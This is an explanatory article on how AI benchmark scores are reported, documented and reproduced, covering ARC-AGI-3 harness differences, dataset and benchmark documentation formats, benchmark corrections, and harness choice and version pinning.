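# Reporting, reproducing and documenting AI evaluations

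## What an evaluation report contains and why the score alone is not enough

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It usually produces a number, such as the share of exam questions a model answered correctly. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation report is whatever the testers publish with the number so that other people can interpret it, check it or repeat the test. It may be a paper, a leaderboard page, part of a model card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) or only a footnote.

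### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship language model. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, published its own test of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores are for the same model on the same hidden games, calculated with the same formula. They differ because the software connecting the model to the games was different, mainly in how much memory it gave the model.

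Each move in these games is a new request to the model, and a game can take hundreds of moves. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI had already measured what these two features do for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The official July harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

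ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
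| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two famous numbers come from different effort settings, "max" and "high". At equal effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Oddly, Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several, so nobody can tell from this table how much of such a difference is due to chance.

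The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because ARC Prize puts every model behind the same plain interface. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to someone who plans to build on Astra with OpenAI's own memory features. Mixing the two scores misleads readers. In the results table on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. News outlets repeated the comparison with Sol. One of them, TNW, later corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like figures. That is still a very large jump, but about 37 of the 92 points in the original comparison came from the setup.

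The lower score is not necessarily the "real" one. OpenAI argues that a harness that discards reasoning tests the model in a condition it wasn't trained for and in which few customers use it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly accepted this argument in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." Using an identical interface for every model can also favour one company over another. The same article raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

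### From one puzzle to a published percentage

A single game shows where each part of a score comes from. Each game is an item, meaning one question or task in a benchmark. ARC Prize identifies games by short codes, and s5i5, one of the 25 public games, has eight levels. Items also have versions. ARC Prize's changelog records replacements of s5i5 and more than a dozen other games, so a score on "s5i5" is ambiguous without the version code.

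The harness is the software that loads the items, sends the model text called a prompt, and computes the score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, prints the standing instruction, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The harness adds the current screen, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours.

The model call also includes sampling settings, which control how the model generates text. Examples are the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the maximum length of the output. ARC Prize publishes a configuration file for each model with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits (a token is a word or a piece of one).

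The model ends its output with an action, which is a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. The software carries out the action, fetches the next screen and calls the model again. The scaffold is this control loop plus the memory, tools and retries around the model. ARC Prize also calls the scaffold a "harness", and its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses have different scaffolds. Elicitation means adjusting the scaffold, prompt, tools or budget to draw out a model's best performance.

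A run is one complete pass over all the items. The run record consists of the stored prompts, outputs, tool calls, errors and item scores. ARC Prize publishes part of this record as replays, which let anyone watch Astra play s5i5 move by move.

Next comes the item score. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. If the model finishes level ℓ in *a* actions, and the human baseline is *h* actions, the level score is

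$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first attempt. In an example from ARC Prize's documentation, a model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level. The formula above follows *VISTA* (2026), which describes another harness for these games and reports scores from the official scorer. ARC Prize's paper places the square outside the brackets, which would raise the cap from 1.15 to about 1.32 and contradict the paper's text. A scorer written from that equation alone would get some levels wrong.

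A reporting rule then turns the run record into a published score. It has to cover failures as well as successes. Here an unfinished level scores zero, and the harness stops the model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. Later levels weigh more: level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Take an invented game of five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. A model finishes levels 1 to 3 in 10 actions each, needs 20 for level 4 and fails level 5. Its game score is

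$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 0.25 + 5\cdot 0}{15} \approx 46.7\%$$

The same model behavior would also score 65% as a plain average of the level scores, or 80% as the share of levels finished.

ARC Prize caps each game score, so a model that completes four of five levels cannot score above 66.7%, however quickly it plays. It then averages the scores over 55 semi-private games, which it shows to the companies' servers during testing but does not publish. The public game s5i5 does not count toward the 62.7% or the 99.9%.

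The headline number also depends on which run is reported. OpenAI's launch page gives "the maximum at any effort", which for Astra is 99.9%. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that a draft sent to journalists before the launch had 98.6%. That is also the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort, so a change in the reporting rule would explain the revision, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Even a correct headline score omits information. Because level scores are capped, a model that uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline gets the same score on a level as one that uses half as many. ARC Prize had to report separately that Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page quotes the 96% without naming the harness.

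### Three checks, and what each one needs

**Re-scoring** means recomputing the score from the existing run record, without calling the model again. It catches arithmetic errors, faulty answer keys and disputed scoring rules. It requires the stored outputs for each item, the scoring code or answer key, and the reporting rule. For ARC-AGI-3, the essential data are the action counts per level and the human baselines.

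Scoring rules can change after a run. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would move from the second-best human player to the median player, and that the cap on a level would rise from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point. Anyone with action counts from an older run could convert its score to the new rule with little effort. But re-scoring cannot supply data that the run never recorded. If the harness cut a model off in the middle of a level, only a new run can show whether a few more moves would have solved it.

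**Re-running with the same setup** tests whether the result recurs. When another team does this and aims at the same result, it is a replication. The team needs everything required for re-scoring except the old outputs, plus the exact model version, item versions, harness code, prompt, settings, budget and number of runs. It also needs access to the test items. ARC Prize publishes its code and configurations, but outsiders can replicate results only on the public games, and they can't assume those results hold for the hidden ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, whereas ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's scores on the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, fit the paper's description better.

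Cost matters too. The testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but ARC Prize lists a cost of $26,098 for Astra's 62.7% score, so a team that budgeted from the policy would run out of money.

**Testing the same claim with a different setup** checks the conclusion drawn from the score. If someone concludes from a low score that a model cannot learn unfamiliar games, that conclusion should still hold after a reasonable change of scaffold. OpenAI's July experiment made this kind of check, and the result weakened that reading of Sol's score. A tester needs a precise statement of the claim, including the conditions under which it should hold, and enough detail about the original setup to know what has changed, because otherwise a different result is hard to interpret.

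A different setup can also make a model look more capable than it generally is. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With one harness, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A high score with a purpose-built harness therefore supports little beyond a claim about that harness on those games.

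### Who relies on the number

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVALUATION CARDS* that poor reporting harms mainly the people who use the results. Nearly all the published results they catalogued were missing some setup details, and these gaps harm users in different ways.

Researchers can't tell from a score alone whether a new training method made a model better. A jump from 7.8% to 99.9% could have come partly or entirely from a change in the scaffold. This matters beyond single papers because benchmark results steer the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to one 2012 result on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

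A company buying access to a model needs to know whether its product will resemble the test. Astra's better score also cost less to obtain, $18,817 against $26,098, but a company whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests has little reason to expect either the score or the saving.

For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the dangerous error is often a score that is too low. Sol scored 5.5% on a test of writing exploits for recent browser vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to a limit of 300 turns. Under looser limits, Sol reached 11.5%. A safety team that saw only the lower score would underestimate what the model can do.

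Regulators face the same problem with less access. They often have to rely on a score the model's developer published because no independent score exists. If a rule attached duties to any model scoring above 90% on some test, whether it applied to Astra would depend on a memory setting that, as TNW notes, any developer can switch on through OpenAI's documented interface. The regulator would need to know which setting the tester used and whether customers or attackers could choose a stronger one.

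Documentation formats for evaluations came later than those for datasets and models. Datasheets for datasets, first proposed in 2018, are forms on which the makers of training and test data record where the data came from. Model cards followed in 2019 and had room for test results among other information. Formats devoted to benchmarks and evaluations, such as BenchmarkCards, Audit Cards and Eval Factsheets, appeared mostly from 2024 onward. Reuel and colleagues compare these efforts and find that each covers only part of the path from test design to published score, and that most remain proposals. There is already plenty of advice, as they extracted 730 separate recommendations from 52 papers published from 2020 to 2025.

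## Documenting the benchmark and its data

Readers rely first on the maker's documentation to interpret a benchmark score. The maker should explain why the benchmark exists and what ability its score is meant to reflect. The documentation should state where the items came from, what licence covers them, who wrote or checked the answers, and which items are for development and which for the final test (the splits). It should also cover the scoring rule, known errors, suitable and unsuitable uses, and who handles corrections.

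### Describing the data

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions for dataset makers fall into seven groups:

| Group | What the maker records |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the dataset exists, who made it, who paid |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, labels, splits, known errors |
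| Collection | How and when the data was gathered, by whom, for what pay, with what consent |
| Preprocessing, cleaning, labelling | Changes to the raw data, and whether the raw version survives |
| Uses | Past uses, possible uses, unsuitable uses |
| Distribution | Licence, fees, legal restrictions |
| Maintenance | Contact person, error list, updates, what happens to old versions |

The wording of the questions discourages yes/no answers. Gebru and colleagues also tried the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. They found that teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so they spread those questions across the other sections.

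Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not show that a test measures what it claims to measure (construct validity). A benchmark's maker can accurately describe the origin of a thousand exam questions and still be wrong that they test "reasoning".

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, add detail about the people behind language data, such as the annotators' native language or social background. This detail matters for a benchmark of offensive speech, for instance, because annotators from different backgrounds may label the same sentence differently. Data Cards began at Google as a lighter form of the datasheet, and a 2022 version added interactive visualisation.

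All of these documents are written for people, whereas Croissant, which appeared in 2024, is a format for software to read. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes the format's four components: general information such as name and licence, a list of files, the structure of the records (field names and data types), and machine-learning details such as splits and labels. A program can use this description to load the data without custom code and to detect a missing file or renamed column before anyone runs a test.

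An extension of Croissant covers "responsible AI" information, including collection methods, annotation and limitations. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, now requires this information for every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. Its hosting guidelines don't require dataset hosting when the contribution is an executable environment. Tests of AI agents are often executable environments, so a rule about datasets can leave out much of what users of these tests need to know.

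### Describing the test

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) extended documentation from datasets to benchmarks. Its template keeps the questions about data and adds others about the evaluation method, the metrics and their formulas, how to interpret the results, baseline scores and similar benchmarks. It also has a section on the risks the benchmark targets.

Their card for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in question answering, shows why the formula needs care. BBQ lets a model answer "unknown", and the card defines the bias score as the percentage of the other answers that match a stereotype. The original BBQ paper rescales this share. For questions whose context settles the answer, it uses

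$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1$$

If half of a model's answers match the stereotype and half go against it, its score is 0 under this formula but 50% under the card's definition. Someone who relied on the card alone would report a strong bias where the original paper's formula shows none.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) goes further into the testing procedure. Its 27 questions cover five subjects: who made the evaluation and when, what it evaluates, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is. It adds most on the last two, where the evaluation's maker has to record who or what judges the outputs (a person, a program or another AI model), how much access to the tested model the evaluation needs, and how sensitive the result is to small changes. Bordes and colleagues intend the factsheet to accompany datasheets and model cards,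 so several model cards can refer to one description of a test.

HumanEval, a small benchmark of 164 Python programming problems, shows how a factsheet differs from a datasheet. The table below lists entries from the factsheet that Bordes and colleagues wrote for it. The right-hand column shows whether the standard datasheet questions already cover each entry.

| Information | HumanEval | In a datasheet? |
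|---|---|---|
| Origin | OpenAI, 2021; experienced programmers wrote the problems by hand | Yes |
| Contents | 164 problems, with unit tests (small programs that check the code) | Yes |
| Unsuitable uses | Judging production code or comparing programming languages | Yes |
| Procedure | The model writes a function from a description; software runs it against the tests | No |
| Judge | Program execution | No |
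| Access to the model | Outputs only | No |
| Sensitivity | Prompt formatting affects performance by 10% | No |

Factsheets and datasheets complement each other. For example, the HumanEval factsheet has no entry for a licence, a contact person or a list of errors, all of which a datasheet would include.

Even both together would not be enough to recompute a HumanEval score. The factsheet describes scoring as "pass/fail per test", but the original HumanEval paper counts a solution as correct only if it passes all of a problem's tests. A model that passed nine out of ten tests on every problem would get 90% under the first rule and 0% under the second. HumanEval's usual measure, pass@k, estimates how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it also depends on the number of attempts per problem, which the factsheet omits.

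Another of the sample factsheets appears to confuse two benchmarks. It describes MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 conversation questions, as a continuously updated arena with a weekly leaderboard, a description that fits its sister project, Chatbot Arena. Someone who knows the benchmark still needs to check a completed factsheet.

### How well makers do it

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest assessment of benchmarks themselves. The team interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, reviewed the literature, and drew up 46 criteria for how a benchmark should be designed, implemented, documented and maintained. At least two team members then reviewed each of 24 benchmarks. A benchmark received 15 points for each criterion it met fully, 10 for each it met partly, 5 if its makers only mentioned the issue and 0 otherwise. The team considered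 an average of 10 reasonably good.

The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation. They were weakest in the areas that matter most for replication. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and four more had scripts for only some results. Fourteen reported neither repeated evaluations of the same model nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. Almost none included standardised metadata.

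MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, got the lowest overall quality score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got 11.0. Model developers reported results on both without mentioning this difference.

These numbers are more useful for finding what is missing than for deciding which benchmark to trust. All 46 criteria have equal weight, so a contact address counts as much as a replication script. The reviewers worked from papers, websites and code repositories, so a well-documented benchmark with wrong answers could still score well.

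Whether makers fill in datasheets once a field has adopted them is harder to say. A good test would compare the same kind of dataset before and after a conference introduced a requirement. The available studies instead count what is present at one time, in different places:

- On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, only 1,925 of 6,758 datasets had a non-empty card in July 2022, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). That is 28%.
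- *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that makers documented uses and motivation best. The sections on collection and processing were the emptiest.
- *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS with papers in data journals. At NeurIPS, 65% discussed the limits of generalising from the data and 61% described how the makers validated annotations. In the journals, the shares were 8% and 30%.
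- Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 dataset papers and found 64% of them on average.

The NeurIPS figures are encouraging, but the gap between NeurIPS and the journals doesn't prove that the conference's long-standing promotion of datasheets worked. The gap may also reflect a difference in audience, since NeurIPS papers are written for machine-learning researchers and journal papers often aren't. Rules also differ widely between venues. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reported that two other leading conferences, ICML and ICLR, required no datasheet or checklist for dataset papers, while the main language-processing conferences encouraged but did not require them.

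The averages also don't show which facts are missing. In the Arda and colleagues sample, more than 90% of papers described uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the period of data collection. That date is important for a benchmark because it helps users judge whether a model could have seen the items during training.

### Corrections, versions and retirement

Some benchmark errors are found only after years of use. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that ask a model to fix real problems in open-source software and use tests to check whether the fix works. Human reviewers had screened the 500 tasks in one version, SWE-bench Verified, for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

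The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of all 500, and this is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Auditing only failures can find tests that are too strict, but not tests so loose that wrong solutions pass, because those tasks look like successes. Fixing only the errors found this way would therefore tend to raise scores.

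OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which better tests can't fix. It concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, so the sensible step is to retire it. BetterBench recommends that makers clearly mark a retired benchmark wherever its results appear, archive its data and code, and point users to alternatives. Without such a mark, a buyer who sees the name "Verified" on an old results page has no reason to doubt the results.

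In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder related benchmark, were broken too. This is a share of all public tasks, so it is not comparable with the 59.4%. If every broken task rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 70%. The actual maximum depends on how each task is broken, since tests that are too loose raise scores instead. Users therefore need a list of the broken tasks and the fault in each, so that they can exclude those tasks and re-score old results.

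In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs benchmarks, issued v2 of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43.

Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, a score of 40%, and the correction removed seven problems and changed nothing else. If the model had failed all seven, its score would rise to 20/43, or 46.5%. If it had solved all seven, its score would fall to 13/43, or 30.2%. In either case the model's answers would not have changed, so a chart that joined the old and new scores would show progress or decline that never happened.

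Re-scoring can convert an old score if the maker only removed items or corrected answers, but a reworded problem needs a new run. Until someone re-scores or reruns the evaluation, the old and new scores need separate labels, such as "FrontierMath Tier 4, original, 50 problems" and "FrontierMath Tier 4, v2, 43 problems", because the name "FrontierMath" alone is ambiguous after June 2026.

BetterBench recommends giving individual tasks a version number for small changes and releasing a new version of the whole benchmark for large ones. Datasheets already include the necessary questions about an error list and old versions. Gebru and colleagues add that an updated dataset should come with an updated datasheet. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal an unannounced edit, but the maker still has to explain it.

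### Is it worth the effort?

One objection to documentation is that it takes time and few people read it. Gebru and colleagues concede that datasheets always create extra work, and note that they can expose an organisation to legal risk. Simpler formats seem to take little time, however. Writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset, according to an estimate that Al Attrach and colleagues cite. The larger problem is the number of datasets, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than 500,000 public ones. Even at NeurIPS in 2025, 16% of surveyed authors in the datasets track reported trouble with submission, mostly with hosting or with Croissant files.

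There is less evidence about readers. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people with experience of testing models and showed them a card. Most thought it would help them choose and understand benchmarks, and one said the overview and data description alone would be enough for a decision. More than half wanted example items or direct comparisons with similar benchmarks. The study did not test whether people who read a card choose better. Developers reported MMLU and GPQA side by side without comment, which suggests that available information often has little influence.

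Automation reduces the work of documenting a dataset, but more for some parts than others. Software can derive file names, checksums and data types from the files themselves. Al Attrach and colleagues' tool did this in under 33 seconds for each of nine datasets, the largest almost 10 gigabytes. On 25 datasets from the NeurIPS track, it produced valid metadata files for 24 and matched the dataset authors' data types on 97.9% of the fields compared.

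Information that requires reading and judgment is harder to extract. The best system in the Arda and colleagues test, a language model that read each paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. People struggle with some of these fields too. Annotators could not agree on whether a dataset's "publisher" is the website hosting it, the conference or the authors' institution. A better model would not fix this problem, because the field's definition is unclear.

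Machine-written entries tend to omit information more often than they invent it. When human reviewers found fault with a drafted entry in that study, 43% of the problems were omissions and about 10% were fabrications. Standard fact-checking does not catch omissions. Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, describe a system that gathers a benchmark's paper and repository data, has a language model write the card, then splits the card into single statements and checks each against the sources. They point out that if a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few Portuguese questions, a card listing only Portuguese would pass this check. They give no accuracy figures for the system.

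It helps to have a benchmark's creators review its documentation. Sokol and colleagues had a language model draft 100 benchmark cards and asked the benchmarks' creators to check them. Of the 25 who responded, 10 found everything correct or asked only for minor clarifications. Sokol and colleagues read the responses as largely confirming the cards' accuracy, but given the other 15 responses, publishing such drafts unchecked is risky.

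There is also a principled argument against automation. Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, so that the answers can still change what they do. A card generated afterwards can't have that effect, and a high completeness score doesn't show that the makers read the questions beforehand. The score Reuel and colleagues use in *Evaluation Cards* averages how many of 28 fields contain an entry, regardless of quality.

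It is reasonable to let software fill in the entries it can compute from the files and check that they still match. The makers should write the purpose, the scoring rule, the unsuitable uses and the error list themselves. These parts are short and the most likely to change how someone interprets a score. Someone also needs to be responsible for keeping them up to date after publication. Sokol and colleagues keep their cards in a public repository that relies on volunteers, and a card for SWE-bench Verified written in 2025 would now mislead readers unless someone had added the audit.

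## Choosing and pinning the evaluation harness

Good documentation tells a tester what a benchmark contains, but the score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the test. A harness works in seven steps:

1. It loads the items.
2. It builds a prompt from each item, often with a few solved examples in front.
3. It calls the model, either to generate text or to get the probability the model gives to a particular text.
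4. It extracts an answer from the output, for instance by searching for "Answer: B".
5. It scores the answer against the key.
6. It aggregates the item scores into one number.
7. It logs what happened.

Each step involves choices that papers rarely mention. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes many of them, based on three years of maintaining a harness. For example, MMLU's official code averages over all the questions, and averaging the scores for its 57 subjects instead changes the result by several percentage points.

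Steps 4 and 5 are hard because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two phrasings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid it by limiting the possible answers, but harnesses still differ in how they determine which option the model chose.

### LLaMA-65B's two scores on MMLU

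In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on MMLU there but 63.4% in Meta's own paper. Meta's team had adapted the benchmark authors' code, while the leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab.

To find the cause, Hugging Face ran three implementations on the same models: the benchmark authors' code, EleutherAI's harness and HELM, a harness from Stanford. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, including these:

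| Model | Benchmark authors' code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked first under EleutherAI's harness but third under the other two. GPT-NeoX-20B even scored higher under EleutherAI's harness, at 33.3% rather than roughly the 25% expected from random guessing. Therefore, no fixed correction could convert one harness's scores into another's.

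The prompts were nearly identical, except that EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:". The scoring methods differed more, as an invented question shows. Its correct answer is B, and the model assigns these probabilities to the next token after the prompt: "The" 0.40, B 0.25, A 0.20, C 0.10 and D 0.05.

The benchmark authors' code compares only the four letters, so B wins. HELM takes the most likely token of all, which is "The", and marks the item wrong. EleutherAI's harness at that time compared the full answers, letter and text together. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *m* tokens, it added up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

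$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Every token adds a negative number, so long answers tend to lose. A tester can correct for this by dividing the sum by the answer's length. Suppose that answer A has a sum of -8.0 over 4 tokens and 32 bytes, that B has -12.0 over 8 tokens and 40 bytes, and that C and D are far behind:

| Scoring rule | A | B | Model's answer | Correct? |
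|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely letter | 0.20 | 0.25 | B | Yes |
| Most likely token | 0.20 | 0.25 | "The" (0.40) | No |
| Full text, sum | -8.0 | -12.0 | A | No |
| Full text, per token | -2.0 | -1.5 | B | Yes |
| Full text, per byte | -0.25 | -0.30 | A | No |

Even the term "length-normalised accuracy" is ambiguous, as the table shows. Hugging Face describes the length correction as dividing by the number of tokens. Biderman and colleagues say that their harness's normalised score divides by the number of bytes instead, because models split text into tokens differently.

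Hugging Face compared whole implementations, so its results don't show how much of the 14.8-point gap between the benchmark authors' code and EleutherAI's harness came from scoring rather than the prompt or other details. Volunteers later rewrote the harness's MMLU task to match the benchmark authors' method, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. A score reported as "MMLU with lm-evaluation-harness" could therefore come from either of two scoring methods, and readers can tell which only from the code version.

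Many companies don't reveal token probabilities for their models, so testers often have to extract answers from generated text. On GPQA Diamond, a four-choice science test, Epoch AI gives no points unless the output contains "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that guessed at random but formatted only 60% of its answers properly would also get 15%, so the score alone is weak evidence of how much science the model knows. Testers should report how many answers the harness failed to read.

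*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reports failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. The repositories also treat failures differently from one another. OpenAI Evals converts some invalid outputs from a judge model into fixed scores, whereas Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, shows errors item by item.

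### The main harnesses in 2026

Three open-source harnesses cover most of what a tester is likely to need:

| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | EleutherAI | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) | UK AI Security Institute |
| Design | Runs any benchmark on any model | Runs chosen benchmarks under uniform conditions | Supplies parts for building tests, including tests of agents |
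| Scoring | Token probabilities or generated text, depending on the task | On MMLU, the model must generate the letter | Depends on the scorer, which may be another model |
| Logging | Saves each item's output if the user switches this on | Stanford published all raw prompts and outputs for MMLU | Structured log of settings, software versions, items and errors |
| Users | Hundreds of papers, and companies such as NVIDIA and Cohere | Stanford's own leaderboards | METR and Epoch AI, among others |

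The users in the first column come from EleutherAI's *lm-eval* page, so they are the maintainer's own claim.

Biderman and colleagues leave the choice of benchmarks to the user but set a default procedure for each one. If the companies that train models broadly agree on a procedure, the harness follows it. Otherwise, it follows a clear official implementation, then any agreement among testers, and finally whichever of the commonly used options the maintainers prefer.

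They put model developers first for practical reasons. Developers are harder to persuade than testers, and they often learn first how to test new kinds of models. Many also keep their models closed, so outsiders can compare results only by copying the developer's procedure. Copying it makes published scores easier to compare, but it also gives developers influence over how others test their models. The same paper describes evaluations as advertisements and warns that developers have reasons to choose flattering prompts.

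HELM prioritizes testing models uniformly. In Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), every model received the same five solved examples per subject, and every model except Claude received the same prompts. HELM is still used for newer leaderboards, including an Arabic one on which Stanford CRFM tested Qwen3 and Llama 4 models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* supports tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model. It can also run a model's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. A companion library, Inspect Evals, supplies more than 200 ready-made tests. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench among popular libraries, each of which uses its own prompt for the same test.

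To extend an existing series of scores, a tester should use the harness that produced it. For a new series, lm-evaluation-harness suits open models whose token probabilities are available, and Inspect suits agents. Models that reason in text before answering need extra care, because probability scoring leaves no room for that reasoning. Version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) blocked the combination of thinking mode and probability scoring. Earlier versions accepted it and failed silently.

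### Pinning a run

Pinning means recording the exact version of everything on the tester's side that could change the score. The harness's name alone doesn't identify the version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. Users also don't all upgrade at the same time. On pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026) page, the most downloaded version accounted for only 6.2% of downloads over three months, including automated ones.

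| What to pin | What to record | What could otherwise change |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Full commit hash, the identifier of one saved state of the code | Prompts, scoring, treatment of errors |
| Task | The task's own version number | The test's logic |
| Dataset | Commit hash of the data repository, or a checksum of the file | Items and answer key |
| Container (the packaged environment in which an agent works) | Image digest, a code computed from the image's contents | Programs and libraries the agent can use |
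| Local changes | A file listing every edit, or "none" | Anything |

Task versions in Inspect Evals consist of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Task Versioning* policy, the number rises when new results may not be comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to call the task differently. If nothing else differs, scores from 2-A and 2-C are therefore comparable, but scores from 2-C and 3-C may not be. The institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that testers who ignore the number may credit a model with an improvement that came from a change in the task.

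Inspect records much of this automatically. The log format in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* includes the commit hash, a flag for uncommitted edits, software versions, model settings, and the dataset's location and item identifiers. But the dataset entry has no field for a revision, so if a benchmark's maker corrects a question without changing its identifier or the dataset's location, the entry stays the same. The tester can still find the change by comparing the item texts if both runs saved them.

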